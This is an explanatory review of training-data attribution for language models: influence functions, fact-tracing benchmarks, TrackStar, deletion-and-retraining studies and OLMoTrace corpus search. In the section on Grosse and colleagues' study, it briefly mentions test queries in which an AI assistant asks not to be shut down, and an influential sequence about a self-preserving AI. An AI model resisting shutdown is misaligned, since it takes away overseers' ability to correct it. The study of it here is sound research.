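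EK-FAC approximates each layer's full curvature matrix using two much smaller tables. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the slopes of the loss at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two tables have 17 million in total. Combining the tables assumes that the inputs and the slopes are independent. To correct some of the resulting error, EK-FAC takes the main directions of curvature from the tables and measures the strength of each direction again, using gradients from the whole layer.

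Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature. In the example with two weights, a damping of 0.1 reduces the second weight's contribution from 10 to 5. Without damping, directions in which the loss is almost flat could dominate the scores.

Grosse and colleagues calculated scores only for the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers, which make up most of the model, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Even with EK-FAC, they had to compute a gradient for every document they scored, and doing this for a whole corpus takes as much computation as pretraining. They therefore scored many outputs in a single pass over a sample of the corpus, usually at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

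### What the scores estimate

The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches such a point, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined how much these departures make influence scores differ from the results of retraining.

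"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" divides the discrepancy between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. The first arises because an influence function starts from the trained weights, while retraining starts from scratch and may reach different weights. The second comes from damping, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The third arises when the model has not finished training, because training it further changes its predictions even if no document is removed. The other two are calculation errors, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving for H⁻¹ only approximately. The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy in every neural network tested, including a small language model.

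The scores were a much better match for what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the weights that minimize the following sum:

(1/N) Σ D(new prediction on zᵢ, old prediction on zᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

D measures how far the model's new predictions on the training data depart from its old ones, θₛ is the weights at the end of training, and λ is the damping. When ε is negative, the middle term favors weights that predict document z less well. The other two terms penalize changes to the model's other predictions and large changes to its weights. The result describes how a finished model would change if someone made it partly unlearn one document while disturbing as little else as possible.

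In one test, Bae and colleagues trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence scores and the change in test loss, measured in three ways.

| Model | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the finished weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
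| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 deletions, but the difference between the last column and the other two is large enough to be clear. Later work adopts the same interpretation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the practical formula as the exact influence for the proximal response, not an approximation to retraining, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates of group influence against the proximal response.

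Training randomness may explain some of the mismatch between estimated influence and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that estimates had close to zero correlation with leave-one-out results in individual runs of a small network. When they averaged over very many runs, the effects of removing single examples appeared, and an attribution method that follows the whole course of training could predict them. Such averaging takes a lot of computation even at a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of the smallest GPT-2 model to check its scores against 50 individual deletions from a set of 1,024 text sequences.

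For a factual claim, the difference between the proximal response and retraining could matter a great deal. If an early document introduced a person's name and later documents built on it, a model retrained without the early document might learn less from the later ones. An influence score is unlikely to capture this, because it describes only small changes around the finished weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores probably miss such effects. They found that EK-FAC matched the proximal response reasonably well on a language model with 810 million weights, but they didn't check it against retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

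### Influence in models with up to 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Each query was a prompt with a fixed completion, and the queries included simple facts, mathematics, programming and conversations in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. A larger model wrote the assistant's responses, so the scores show which training sequences made those responses more likely in the four models, not why the larger model wrote them.

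For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the score divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor. Very high scores are therefore rare, but less rare than under a bell curve. The researchers fitted the curve to the top 500 of about 5 million sequences. For three queries, including one about the composition of water, the fitted curve had such a heavy tail that its standard deviation was infinite. For these queries, searching more of the corpus could find a sequence with a much higher score than any found so far.

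In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences (50,000 out of 5 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic, where the study was carried out, concluded that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence, but the influence is "still diffuse".

The percentages are also rough because they leave out every sequence that made the output less likely. If thousands of sequences have small random effects that nearly cancel out, counting only the positive effects makes their total look large and the top sequences' share look small. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the concentration for this reason, and they know of no good way to correct them.

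Grosse and colleagues interpret an influence score of 1 as meaning that one more copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1 nat. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-weight model, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. Since the completions contained far more than 1 nat of information, they concluded that the models had learned them from the "collective contributions of many training examples" and not from one or a handful.

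The method can detect copied text. For six queries that quoted famous passages, the most influential sequences always contained the same passage. For the assistant's ordinary responses, the researchers found no clear case of a copied sentence, and no single sequence dominated.

A sequence can score high without supporting the output in the ordinary sense. For a response about manufacturing paperclips, one influential sequence for the smallest model scored 0.910 and consisted of the word "paper" repeated. An influential sequence for the largest model scored only 0.075, but it discussed the risks of an AI that wants to preserve itself, which was much closer to the response.

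A document can also state a fact and have little influence on a model's claim about it. Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and calculated how much each would influence a claim that began with the office and ended with his name. Sentences in the same order had high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that put Pfaff's name first had much less, and deleting the words about the presidency did not change it, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The models had not trained on these sentences, so the test shows the effect of a small push toward each one. Full training might have a different effect.

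### How many documents would 13.1 nats take?

Suppose that training raises the probability of a completion from one in a million to one half. The gain in log-probability is:

ln(0.5 / 0.000001) ≈ 13.1 nats

If effects add and no sequence contributes more than 0.1 nats, at least 132 sequences must have contributed. If most contribute 0.01 nats, the number is above 1,300. A one-word claim needs fewer. At 0.1 nats each, 45 sequences would raise the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 90%.

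The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that effects add. An influence score measures how adding or removing one document would change a model trained on all the others, so redundant documents get low scores. In the earlier example with eight interchangeable documents, removing one lowers the log-probability by about 0.001 nats. At that rate, gaining 13.1 nats would seem to require more than 13,000 documents, although any one of the eight could produce the claim alone.

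*Integrated Influence* (2025) makes a similar objection to leave-one-out measurements. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target, partly because it can miss the effects of groups.

Scores also shrink as the model becomes more confident in an output. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99%, the gradient of the output's loss is about a fiftieth as large as it would be at 50%, other things being equal, so every document's score for the claim is smaller too.

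In the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest influence score for a continuation of the Gettysburg Address was 0.452. For the second half of Tolstoy's sentence about happy and unhappy families, it was 0.009, although the top 100 sequences all contained near-identical text. The Gettysburg completion was longer, at 47 words to nine, but that fivefold difference is much smaller than the fiftyfold difference in scores. A plausible explanation is that the corpus contained so many copies of Tolstoy's sentence that one more made almost no difference. If scores are added, a gain of 13.1 nats on the Tolstoy completion would take about 1,460 sequences like the top one, but this does not show that the model needed that many copies to learn the nine words.

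Adding up scores is less misleading in some cases. In the insertion experiment with OLMo 2, the effects of up to 32 copies of a paper did roughly add up. The effects of the documents behind the assistant's long responses may also add up. The most influential sequences for those responses were quite varied and shared themes with the response rather than wording, so they were less likely to be substitutes for one another. The conclusion that many examples contributed is therefore more convincing for those responses than for a short, well-known fact.

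Adding scores also becomes less reliable for larger sets of documents. Bae and colleagues found that the error from assuming a linear response rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data. The gap between retraining from the finished weights and retraining from the beginning also grew. Yet an auditor would need to predict the effect of a large removal when many documents support a claim.

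If the scores are accurate, cover the whole corpus, and are all small, then no single document is necessary. Removing a document that contributes 0.1 nats would lower a probability of 90% only to about 81%. A small set of documents could still be sufficient, because the scores don't measure what one document would do in a corpus without the others.

Even the conclusion about necessary documents needs some caution, because Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and could have missed an important document. Several of their factual queries were also about subjects that many pages discuss, such as the first president of the United States and the Consumer Price Index. Their results don't show what the scores would look like for a fact that appears on just one page.

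### Facts and reasoning in Command R

The next large study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), compared factual questions with simple mathematics. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied EK-FAC to two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions involved arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

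Long completions contain more information than short ones, so the researchers divided each score by the completion's information content in nats. If a document adds 0.02 nats to each of two completions, one containing 2 nats of information and the other 20, its adjusted score is 0.01 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

By this measure, individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on reasoning. Their influence on factual answers was also more specific to each question. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others, whereas the scores for most pairs of factual questions were almost unrelated. The influence of the document at a given rank also varied more among factual questions, especially in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues infer that facts depend on less common documents, so a random sample of the corpus may or may not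 include the ones that matter most for a given question.

They then searched each question's 500 highest-ranked documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer. For this search they divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, which reduces noise.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

Some factual answers appeared in several of the top documents. In total, there were 30 appearances with the smaller model and 15 with the larger. The answers were often in languages other than English, such as Spanish or Portuguese. Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower figure to its more obscure questions, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. The answers to many reasoning steps were in the 5 million documents, but not in the highly ranked ones. Documents that explained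 how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, ranked near the top for most of the slope questions.

The researchers chose factual questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly. A document that influenced a wrong answer need not contain the right one, so the 55% and 30% figures are not the share of correct claims with a supporting document near the top. A top-ranked document may also state a fact without having taught it to the model, and it takes controlled tests to determine whether it did.

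In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the positive influence on reasoning than on facts, so the influence on factual answers was not more concentrated in every sense. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the amount of influence per document rather than the share of the total. For example, if five documents contribute 0.02 nats each and 95 contribute 0.01 each, the top five supply about 10% of the total. They would still supply about 10% if all 100 scores were a tenth as large.

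Ruis and colleagues had expected influence to be more concentrated for factual questions than for reasoning questions. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact repeatedly to memorize it, which would spread the influence over more documents. But they warn that the difference could be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

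Sampling makes it especially hard to find the source of a fact that only a few documents state. Suppose a sample contains one in every thousand training documents. The chance that it includes at least one document stating a given fact is only 1% if ten documents state the fact, and 63% if a thousand do. For an obscure fact, the highest-ranked documents in the sample may be weak, indirect influences, even if the model learned the fact from one or two pages outside the sample. Influence would then look widely spread only because the sample missed the important documents.

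### More recent measurements

Experiments with small training sets can avoid the sampling problem by scoring every document. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC, a method that traces influence through the whole training process, on a model trained on 236 documents. About half of these were Wikipedia edits made by animal welfare advocates. The training was repeated with five different document orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were all advocacy edits, while only about half of the top ten were advocacy edits for general questions about the same subjects.

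This shows that the same group of documents can stand out consistently across training runs. The model may not have needed any particular edit, though, because the others could have had much the same effect. Finding such a group among 236 documents is also much easier than among billions.

Some newer scores can't be used to measure how many nats each document contributes. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, scale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking. The resulting score measures only how similar the gradients' directions are, so a document with a score of 0.2 could add a whole nat or a thousandth of one.

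Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. measured influence in models with at most 52 billion weights, and Grosse et al. described theirs as far smaller than the best models of 2023. A larger model might depend less on any one page because its corpus repeats more facts. But it might also learn more from a page it sees once, which would increase the influence of single documents on obscure claims.

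## Whether the highest-scoring documents matter

Attribution methods usually return a short list of training documents, often the ten with the highest scores. For the claim that Paris is the capital of France, the list might contain pages that state the fact, pages that made the model more likely to output it, or pages that did neither.

### Benchmarks for fact tracing

Akyürek and colleagues built the first benchmark for "fact tracing", their name for finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact. To get facts with a known source, they found facts that a pretrained model could not complete and fine-tuned the model on sentences stating them. If the model could then complete a fact, it had probably learned it from the new sentences, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

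The sentences came from summaries of encyclopedia articles, with one name blanked out for the model to fill in. The benchmark has 31,479 test questions and about 1.56 million training examples. On average, 83 training examples state the fact in a given question, counting a sentence once for each different name blanked out.

In tests, two kinds of attribution method found the right sentences less reliably than BM25, the keyword search from the removal experiments, which doesn't use the model. One, TracIn, compares the gradients of the question and of a training example at several points during training. The other compares the model's internal representations of the two texts.

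They suggested two reasons. The questions and the sentences shared a lot of wording, which helps a keyword search. The model may also have nearly known some of the facts already, in which case fine-tuning would change little and the gradients would carry little signal, a problem they call saturation. To avoid both problems, they made a second benchmark about invented entities with several names each, so that "entity-4" and "IV-entity" mean the same thing. Attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this benchmark, especially when the wording varied.

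Both benchmarks count every sentence that states the fact as a correct answer. Each fact has dozens of such sentences, so the model could probably have learned it without any particular one. A high score therefore shows that a method finds sentences from the group the model learned the fact from, but not that it finds the ones that mattered most.

The first benchmark was also easier than a real search because, to save computation, each method had to rank only a small set of candidates that always included the right sentences. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports how much this affected an attribution method called TRAK. (A different team, whose first author is also called Chang, inserted invented facts into OLMo's training.) On a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first, TRAK scored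 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per question and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences in the collection as candidates.

### TrackStar and keyword search

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar, a method for searching an entire pretraining corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on C4, which they divided into 365 million passages containing 160 billion tokens.

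Like an influence function, TrackStar compares the gradient of a claim with the gradient of each passage after correcting for curvature. It also gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that all the test questions share, because passages that merely resemble the question template would otherwise rank high. It scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because long irrelevant passages would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the compressed gradients for C4 still take up 87 terabytes.

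The test used 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each method, the researchers examined the ten highest-ranked passages in two ways. First, another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. About one in eight of the judgments checked by hand was wrong. Second, the researchers trained the finished 8-billion-weight model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

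| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average gain in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Gecko is a text-embedding model, which compares passages by meaning rather than by wording. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so it is 1/2 if that passage is second.

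BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. The pattern was the same when the researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. One training step on a sentence labeled with the right fact raised the probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's top ten.

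So the passages that most affect a finished model often don't state the fact, but the model may not have learned the fact from them. TrackStar's scores come from gradients at the end of training, and the test measures the effect of one training step from that same point, so it favors a gradient-based method, much as the first test favors a keyword search. A page stating that Munich is in Germany might have had a large effect early in training but have almost none on a model that has already learned the fact. The extra step also exaggerates a passage's effect in pretraining, where it shares each update with many others.

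Retraining without the top-ranked passages would be a more direct test, but Chang and colleagues think it would take too much computation at this scale. Their averages also include 1,592 facts that the 8-billion-weight model got wrong. For those facts, the listed passages would push the model toward the right answer, so they don't explain what the model claimed.

### Passages that rank high without stating the fact

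Most of TrackStar's top passages had some visible connection to the question. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top-ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

A passage that mentions only the answer could still make the answer more likely. If many pages mention New York, a model may tend to output "New York" when asked for a city. Passages can also support a guess based on a person's name. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues found such partial matches more often for less common facts, and suggest that the model relies on associations between names and places when it hasn't learned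 about the person.

Other passages supply one step of an inference. For a prompt about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others are about a similar subject. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage listed a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. A few have no apparent connection, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. The researchers suspect that long or repetitive passages can build up a high score from many slightly relevant words.

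The share of passages that state the fact fell again for the most common facts, whose names appear together in at least 10,000 passages. One possible reason is that some of these facts came from faulty questions, such as one that asks which country "City" is in. Another is saturation, which would make the top-ten list least reliable for claims like the one about Paris, where support is most likely to be redundant.

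An auditor would usually start with an error, so Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these were correct alternatives to the benchmark's answer. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the benchmark's answer was "comedian". Only 7.1% of the top passages stated the model's answer, and a much larger share were partial matches. Many of the errors were therefore probably guesses, and an auditor would have no page to correct.

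TrackStar gave higher ranks to sentences stating the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. The researchers infer that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. But this trend comes from a search of Wikipedia sentences, not the C4 passages the models trained on. It shows that the gradients of a claim and of sentences stating it become more alike as models improve, which could happen whatever text the model learned the claim from. Even for the largest model, the text TrackStar ranked highest raised the answer's probability more than sentences stating the fact did.

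### Deleting the sentences and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to identify facts that a model had learned from particular sentences, then checked whether influence scores found those sentences. They used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts, each with three differently worded statements and a list of possible answers. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings.

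They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. Both models had about 356 million weights. They analyzed only what they call supported facts, which are facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

For every supported fact that a model had learned, they deleted all the sentences they could find that mention both names. If a name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also deleted the sentences that mention only that name. This removed 0.6% of the sentences from Common Corpus and 1.2% from Wikipedia. They then trained a new model on each reduced corpus, from the same starting weights but with the text in a different order.

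| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned from the full corpus | 113 (18.8%) | 659 (20.5%) |
| Learned from the reduced corpus | 91 (15.1%) | 556 (17.3%) |
| Learned from both | 61 | 398 |
| Lost after deletion | 52 | 261 |
| Gained after deletion | 30 | 158 |

The researchers deleted sentences only for facts the original models had learned, about a fifth of the supported facts. The retrained models lost 46% of those learned facts for Common Corpus and 40% for Wikipedia. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points, respectively, partly because the learned facts were a small share of the total and partly because the retrained models also got 30 and 158 facts right that the original models had got wrong.

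Smaller models trained on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus showed a larger effect. The original model had learned 73 supported facts. The retrained model lost 40 of them and gained 12 others.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. If the remaining training documents mention Warsaw too rarely for the model to suggest it as a capital, the model may correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Removing documents that support one fact can therefore correct a claim about something else.

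The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers score an answer. They used the total log-probability of each statement, which favors short answers. When they divided this by length, accuracy fell from 7.9% to 7.1% for Wikipedia but rose from 7.4% to 8.9% for Common Corpus. The table's counts of lost and gained facts therefore apply to only one way of scoring.

### How many of the losses were chance

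The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so some of the losses and gains may come from training randomness rather than the deletion. They did not train a second model on the full corpus, which would have shown how many facts are lost or gained when no text is deleted.

The gains allow a rough estimate of how many losses the deletion caused. If two models train on the same data in different orders, each will know some facts that the other doesn't, and on average the two numbers should be equal. If all 158 gains on Wikipedia were due to chance, then about 158 of the 261 losses probably were too, which leaves 103 caused by the deletion, or 16% of the facts that the first model had learned. If there was no chance variation and competition between answers explains all the gains, the deletion caused all 261 losses, or 40%. For Common Corpus, the same reasoning gives a range from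 22 to 52 facts, or 19% to 46%.

These limits are approximate because the deletion could also have prevented some gains. For example, a deleted sentence about Warsaw might have helped the model learn another fact about Poland.

In *Rewriting History*, models retrained on exactly the same documents missed 10% to 22% of the questions that the original model got right. The same rate here would mean 66 to 145 losses by chance on Wikipedia. The rate here could well be higher, because the text came in a different order and a model had to get all three wordings right.

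There is therefore a considerable chance that any one fact was lost for a reason other than the deleted sentences. But the next part of the study treats all 52 and 261 lost facts as ones that the model had learned from those sentences.

More than half of the learned facts survived the deletion, perhaps for the same reasons as in *Rewriting History*. The retrained models could also have learned them from sentences with only one of the names, which the researchers kept when that name was common.

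### What ranked highest for the lost facts

Sindlinger and colleagues then applied three attribution methods to the original models to rank training sentences for each lost fact. One was K-FAC, a simpler version of the EK-FAC approximation. The other two were a form of TrackStar and a comparison of gradients with no correction for curvature. Each sentence's score was its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one.

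A sentence counted as a hit if it contained both names. On average, 35% of the best method's top ten sentences were hits on Common Corpus, and 26% were on Wikipedia. Every fact had at least ten such sentences in the corpus, so a perfect score was possible.

The search was easier than a search of the whole corpus would be. The methods ranked a sample of 5 million sentences plus the deleted sentences for the fact in question. The full corpora contain about 146 million and 196 million sentences, so a complete search would rank each relevant sentence against roughly 30 to 40 times as many others.

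Among K-FAC's top-ten sentences on Wikipedia, 66% contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top-ten sentences, and most of them mentioned one of the right names. The researchers think these fragments rank high because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other high-ranking sentences expressed the right relation about something else, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany when the question was about the capital of France.

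The 66% may not be mistakes. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make a model more likely to say "Paris". For less common names, the text deleted before retraining included both sentences like this and sentences with both names, so the experiment can't show which kind mattered. Not every hit states the fact, either. A low hit rate therefore shows that the top ten documents differ from the sentences a reader would choose as evidence, but not that those documents had no effect.

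On average, the sentences under test scored higher than the rest of the corpus in most of the comparisons, which covered grammar as well as facts. The hit rate for facts was also generally higher when the original model had learned the fact and the retrained one had not. For Wikipedia, this difference was largest when the researchers required a clear margin between the right and wrong answers. The scores therefore contain some information about where a model learned a fact, but not enough to trust each sentence on a list of ten.

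Grammar is a clearer test because the deletions had a larger effect. After the researchers deleted sentences with words such as "himself" and retrained the model, its accuracy at choosing between sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" fell from 75% to 50%, no better than guessing. Yet at most 30% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained such a word. Many of the others had a related construction, such as "the boy hurt his knee". So even when retraining confirms that a group of sentences mattered, an influence ranking may put other text above them.

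Neither Sindlinger and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues retrained the model without a claim's ten highest-scoring documents, so their results don't show whether any claim depended on those documents.

### Agreement between methods

Influence scores have been questioned for fine-tuning as well as pretraining. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on fine-tuned models. They gave three reasons: approximating the inverse curvature introduces errors, fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum of the loss, and a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

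The deletion experiment addresses part of this criticism. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the weakest of its three methods, so the correction seems to help despite the errors. The third problem would remain even if the calculations were perfect. Li and colleagues also compared texts by the model's internal representations of them, which avoids estimating any change in the weights. But this can show only that two texts are alike, not that one caused the other.

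If different methods gave the same list, a researcher might trust it more. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested how often this happens. They compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal representations, separate embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets, one of them for fact tracing, and scored 1,000 documents for every combination.

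The rankings from gradients and from embedding models were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, accuracy passed 65% only for some pairings of embedding models with methods that use shared words.

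Two methods could produce different top tens even where the figures are higher. For each query, the test learns to predict one method's order from the other's scores, and it can learn to reverse those scores. Two methods that rank every document in opposite orders would appear to agree perfectly. This may help explain why comparisons of raw gradients predicted the influence function's choices well even though the correlation between their full rankings was negligible.

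The overlap also varied greatly from one text to another. In the fact-tracing data, Schoenegger and Roth looked for the text on which two methods' lists of the five most similar documents had the most documents in common. Raw gradients and an embedding model shared four at best, while raw gradients and a method that uses BM25 shared at best one.

Small changes to a single method can also change how it ranks documents. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their compressed version of K-FAC with the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for the 52-billion-weight model, using a few pairs of sentences about grammar. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the type of grammar and the version, but the share of relevant sentences in the top ten differed by at most 6 percentage points. So two lists can look equally convincing to a reader even if the methods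 behind them rank the corpus quite differently.

The comparison of the 12 methods covers only fine-tuned models, and each document makes up a much larger share of the data in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A keyword search and an influence function measure different things, so disagreement between methods doesn't show that all of them are wrong. But when methods disagree, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports a claim about influence and leave out the others, as Schoenegger and Roth warn. A publisher seeking payment, for example, could run all 12 and show only the list that ranks its own pages first.

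## Searching the corpus for matching text

Anyone who has a model's full training data can look for the source of an output by searching it for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

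### How OLMoTrace finds a match

The tool first splits the model's output into tokens and finds every span (an unbroken stretch of text) that appears word for word in the training data. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or form part of a longer matching span.

Comparing every possible span with the whole corpus would take far too long, so the developers prepare an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, like the entries in a dictionary. To find the longest match that starts at a given token, the program looks up the output from that token onward in this list. If the corpus doesn't contain all of that text, the entry that shares the longest opening with it is just before or just after where that text would go. A lookup takes about 40 steps because each step halves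 the part of the list left to search.

Many matches are common phrases, so the second step keeps only the more distinctive ones. The program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of output. For a response of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' speed test, it keeps up to 23 spans.

The third step retrieves up to ten documents for each span, picking them at random if more than ten match. The fourth merges overlapping spans and combines excerpts from the same document. The last step ranks the documents with BM25, the keyword search from the removal experiments, using the user's prompt and the model's response as the query. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds per response.

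### What a match means

Liu, Blanton and colleagues suggest using the tool to check facts. For example, when OLMo wrote a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, the tool displayed training documents with the same words, and a user could look up the original web page. But they warn against interpreting a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or as evidence or a citation for it.

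A document can contain the words of a claim without supporting it. A page that says "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from space" contains the whole claim while denying it. The developers assume that documents sharing words with an output are likely to have influenced it, but they call this a heuristic. Their evaluation measured relevance rather than influence, and GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents in 98 conversations to be on the right topic.

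The list can also make a claim's support look narrower than it is. Suppose a model writes "Paris is the capital of France and the seat of its parliament", and only one page contains the whole sentence. The tool looks for the longest match, so it returns that page, even if thousands of others state the first half.

A small change in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points lower than that of a competing method.

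The matching words may not include the claim. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same kind of search to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and 12% in its explanation, but only about 1% were in the decision. The low share is unsurprising because a decision takes few words, but the matches still do little to help find the source of the judgment.

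### When a match is evidence of memorization

Long matches are better evidence that a model has memorized a text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives the example of a lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023, with an exhibit showing GPT-4 reproducing large parts of its articles. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) restates a widely used definition, from work led by Nicholas Carlini. A training passage is extractable if the model reproduces it when given the text that came before it in training. At each position i, the passage's token must be the model's first choice:

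xᵢ = argmax p(x′ | preceding text, x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) distinguish extraction from completion. A model completes a text if it produces the expected continuation. To call this extraction, a researcher must also show that the text was in the training data.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that extracting a passage from a model is evidence that the model's weights encode it. Extraction doesn't identify which document the model learned the passage from, since the corpus may contain many copies. k-eidetic memorization is a stricter definition that covers only extractable passages found in at most k training documents.

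The length of the match matters because models often produce short passages by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, quote a comparison from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token continuations that weren't in its training data about 24% as often as ones that were. For 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.02% of those outside its training data and 0.74% of those in it.

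Most short factual claims are well under 50 tokens long. "Paris is the capital of France" has about seven. Barmina and colleagues chose test sentences that did not appear in the training data, and even these contained matching spans averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens. Finding the exact words of a short claim in the corpus is therefore almost no evidence that the model memorized them from there.

### How often reproduced passages occur in the corpus

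In 2021, Carlini and his co-authors found that GPT-2, without any prompt, reproduced licenses, code and other text that was duplicated in its training data. Later studies found that models were much more likely to memorize a passage if it appeared there several times.

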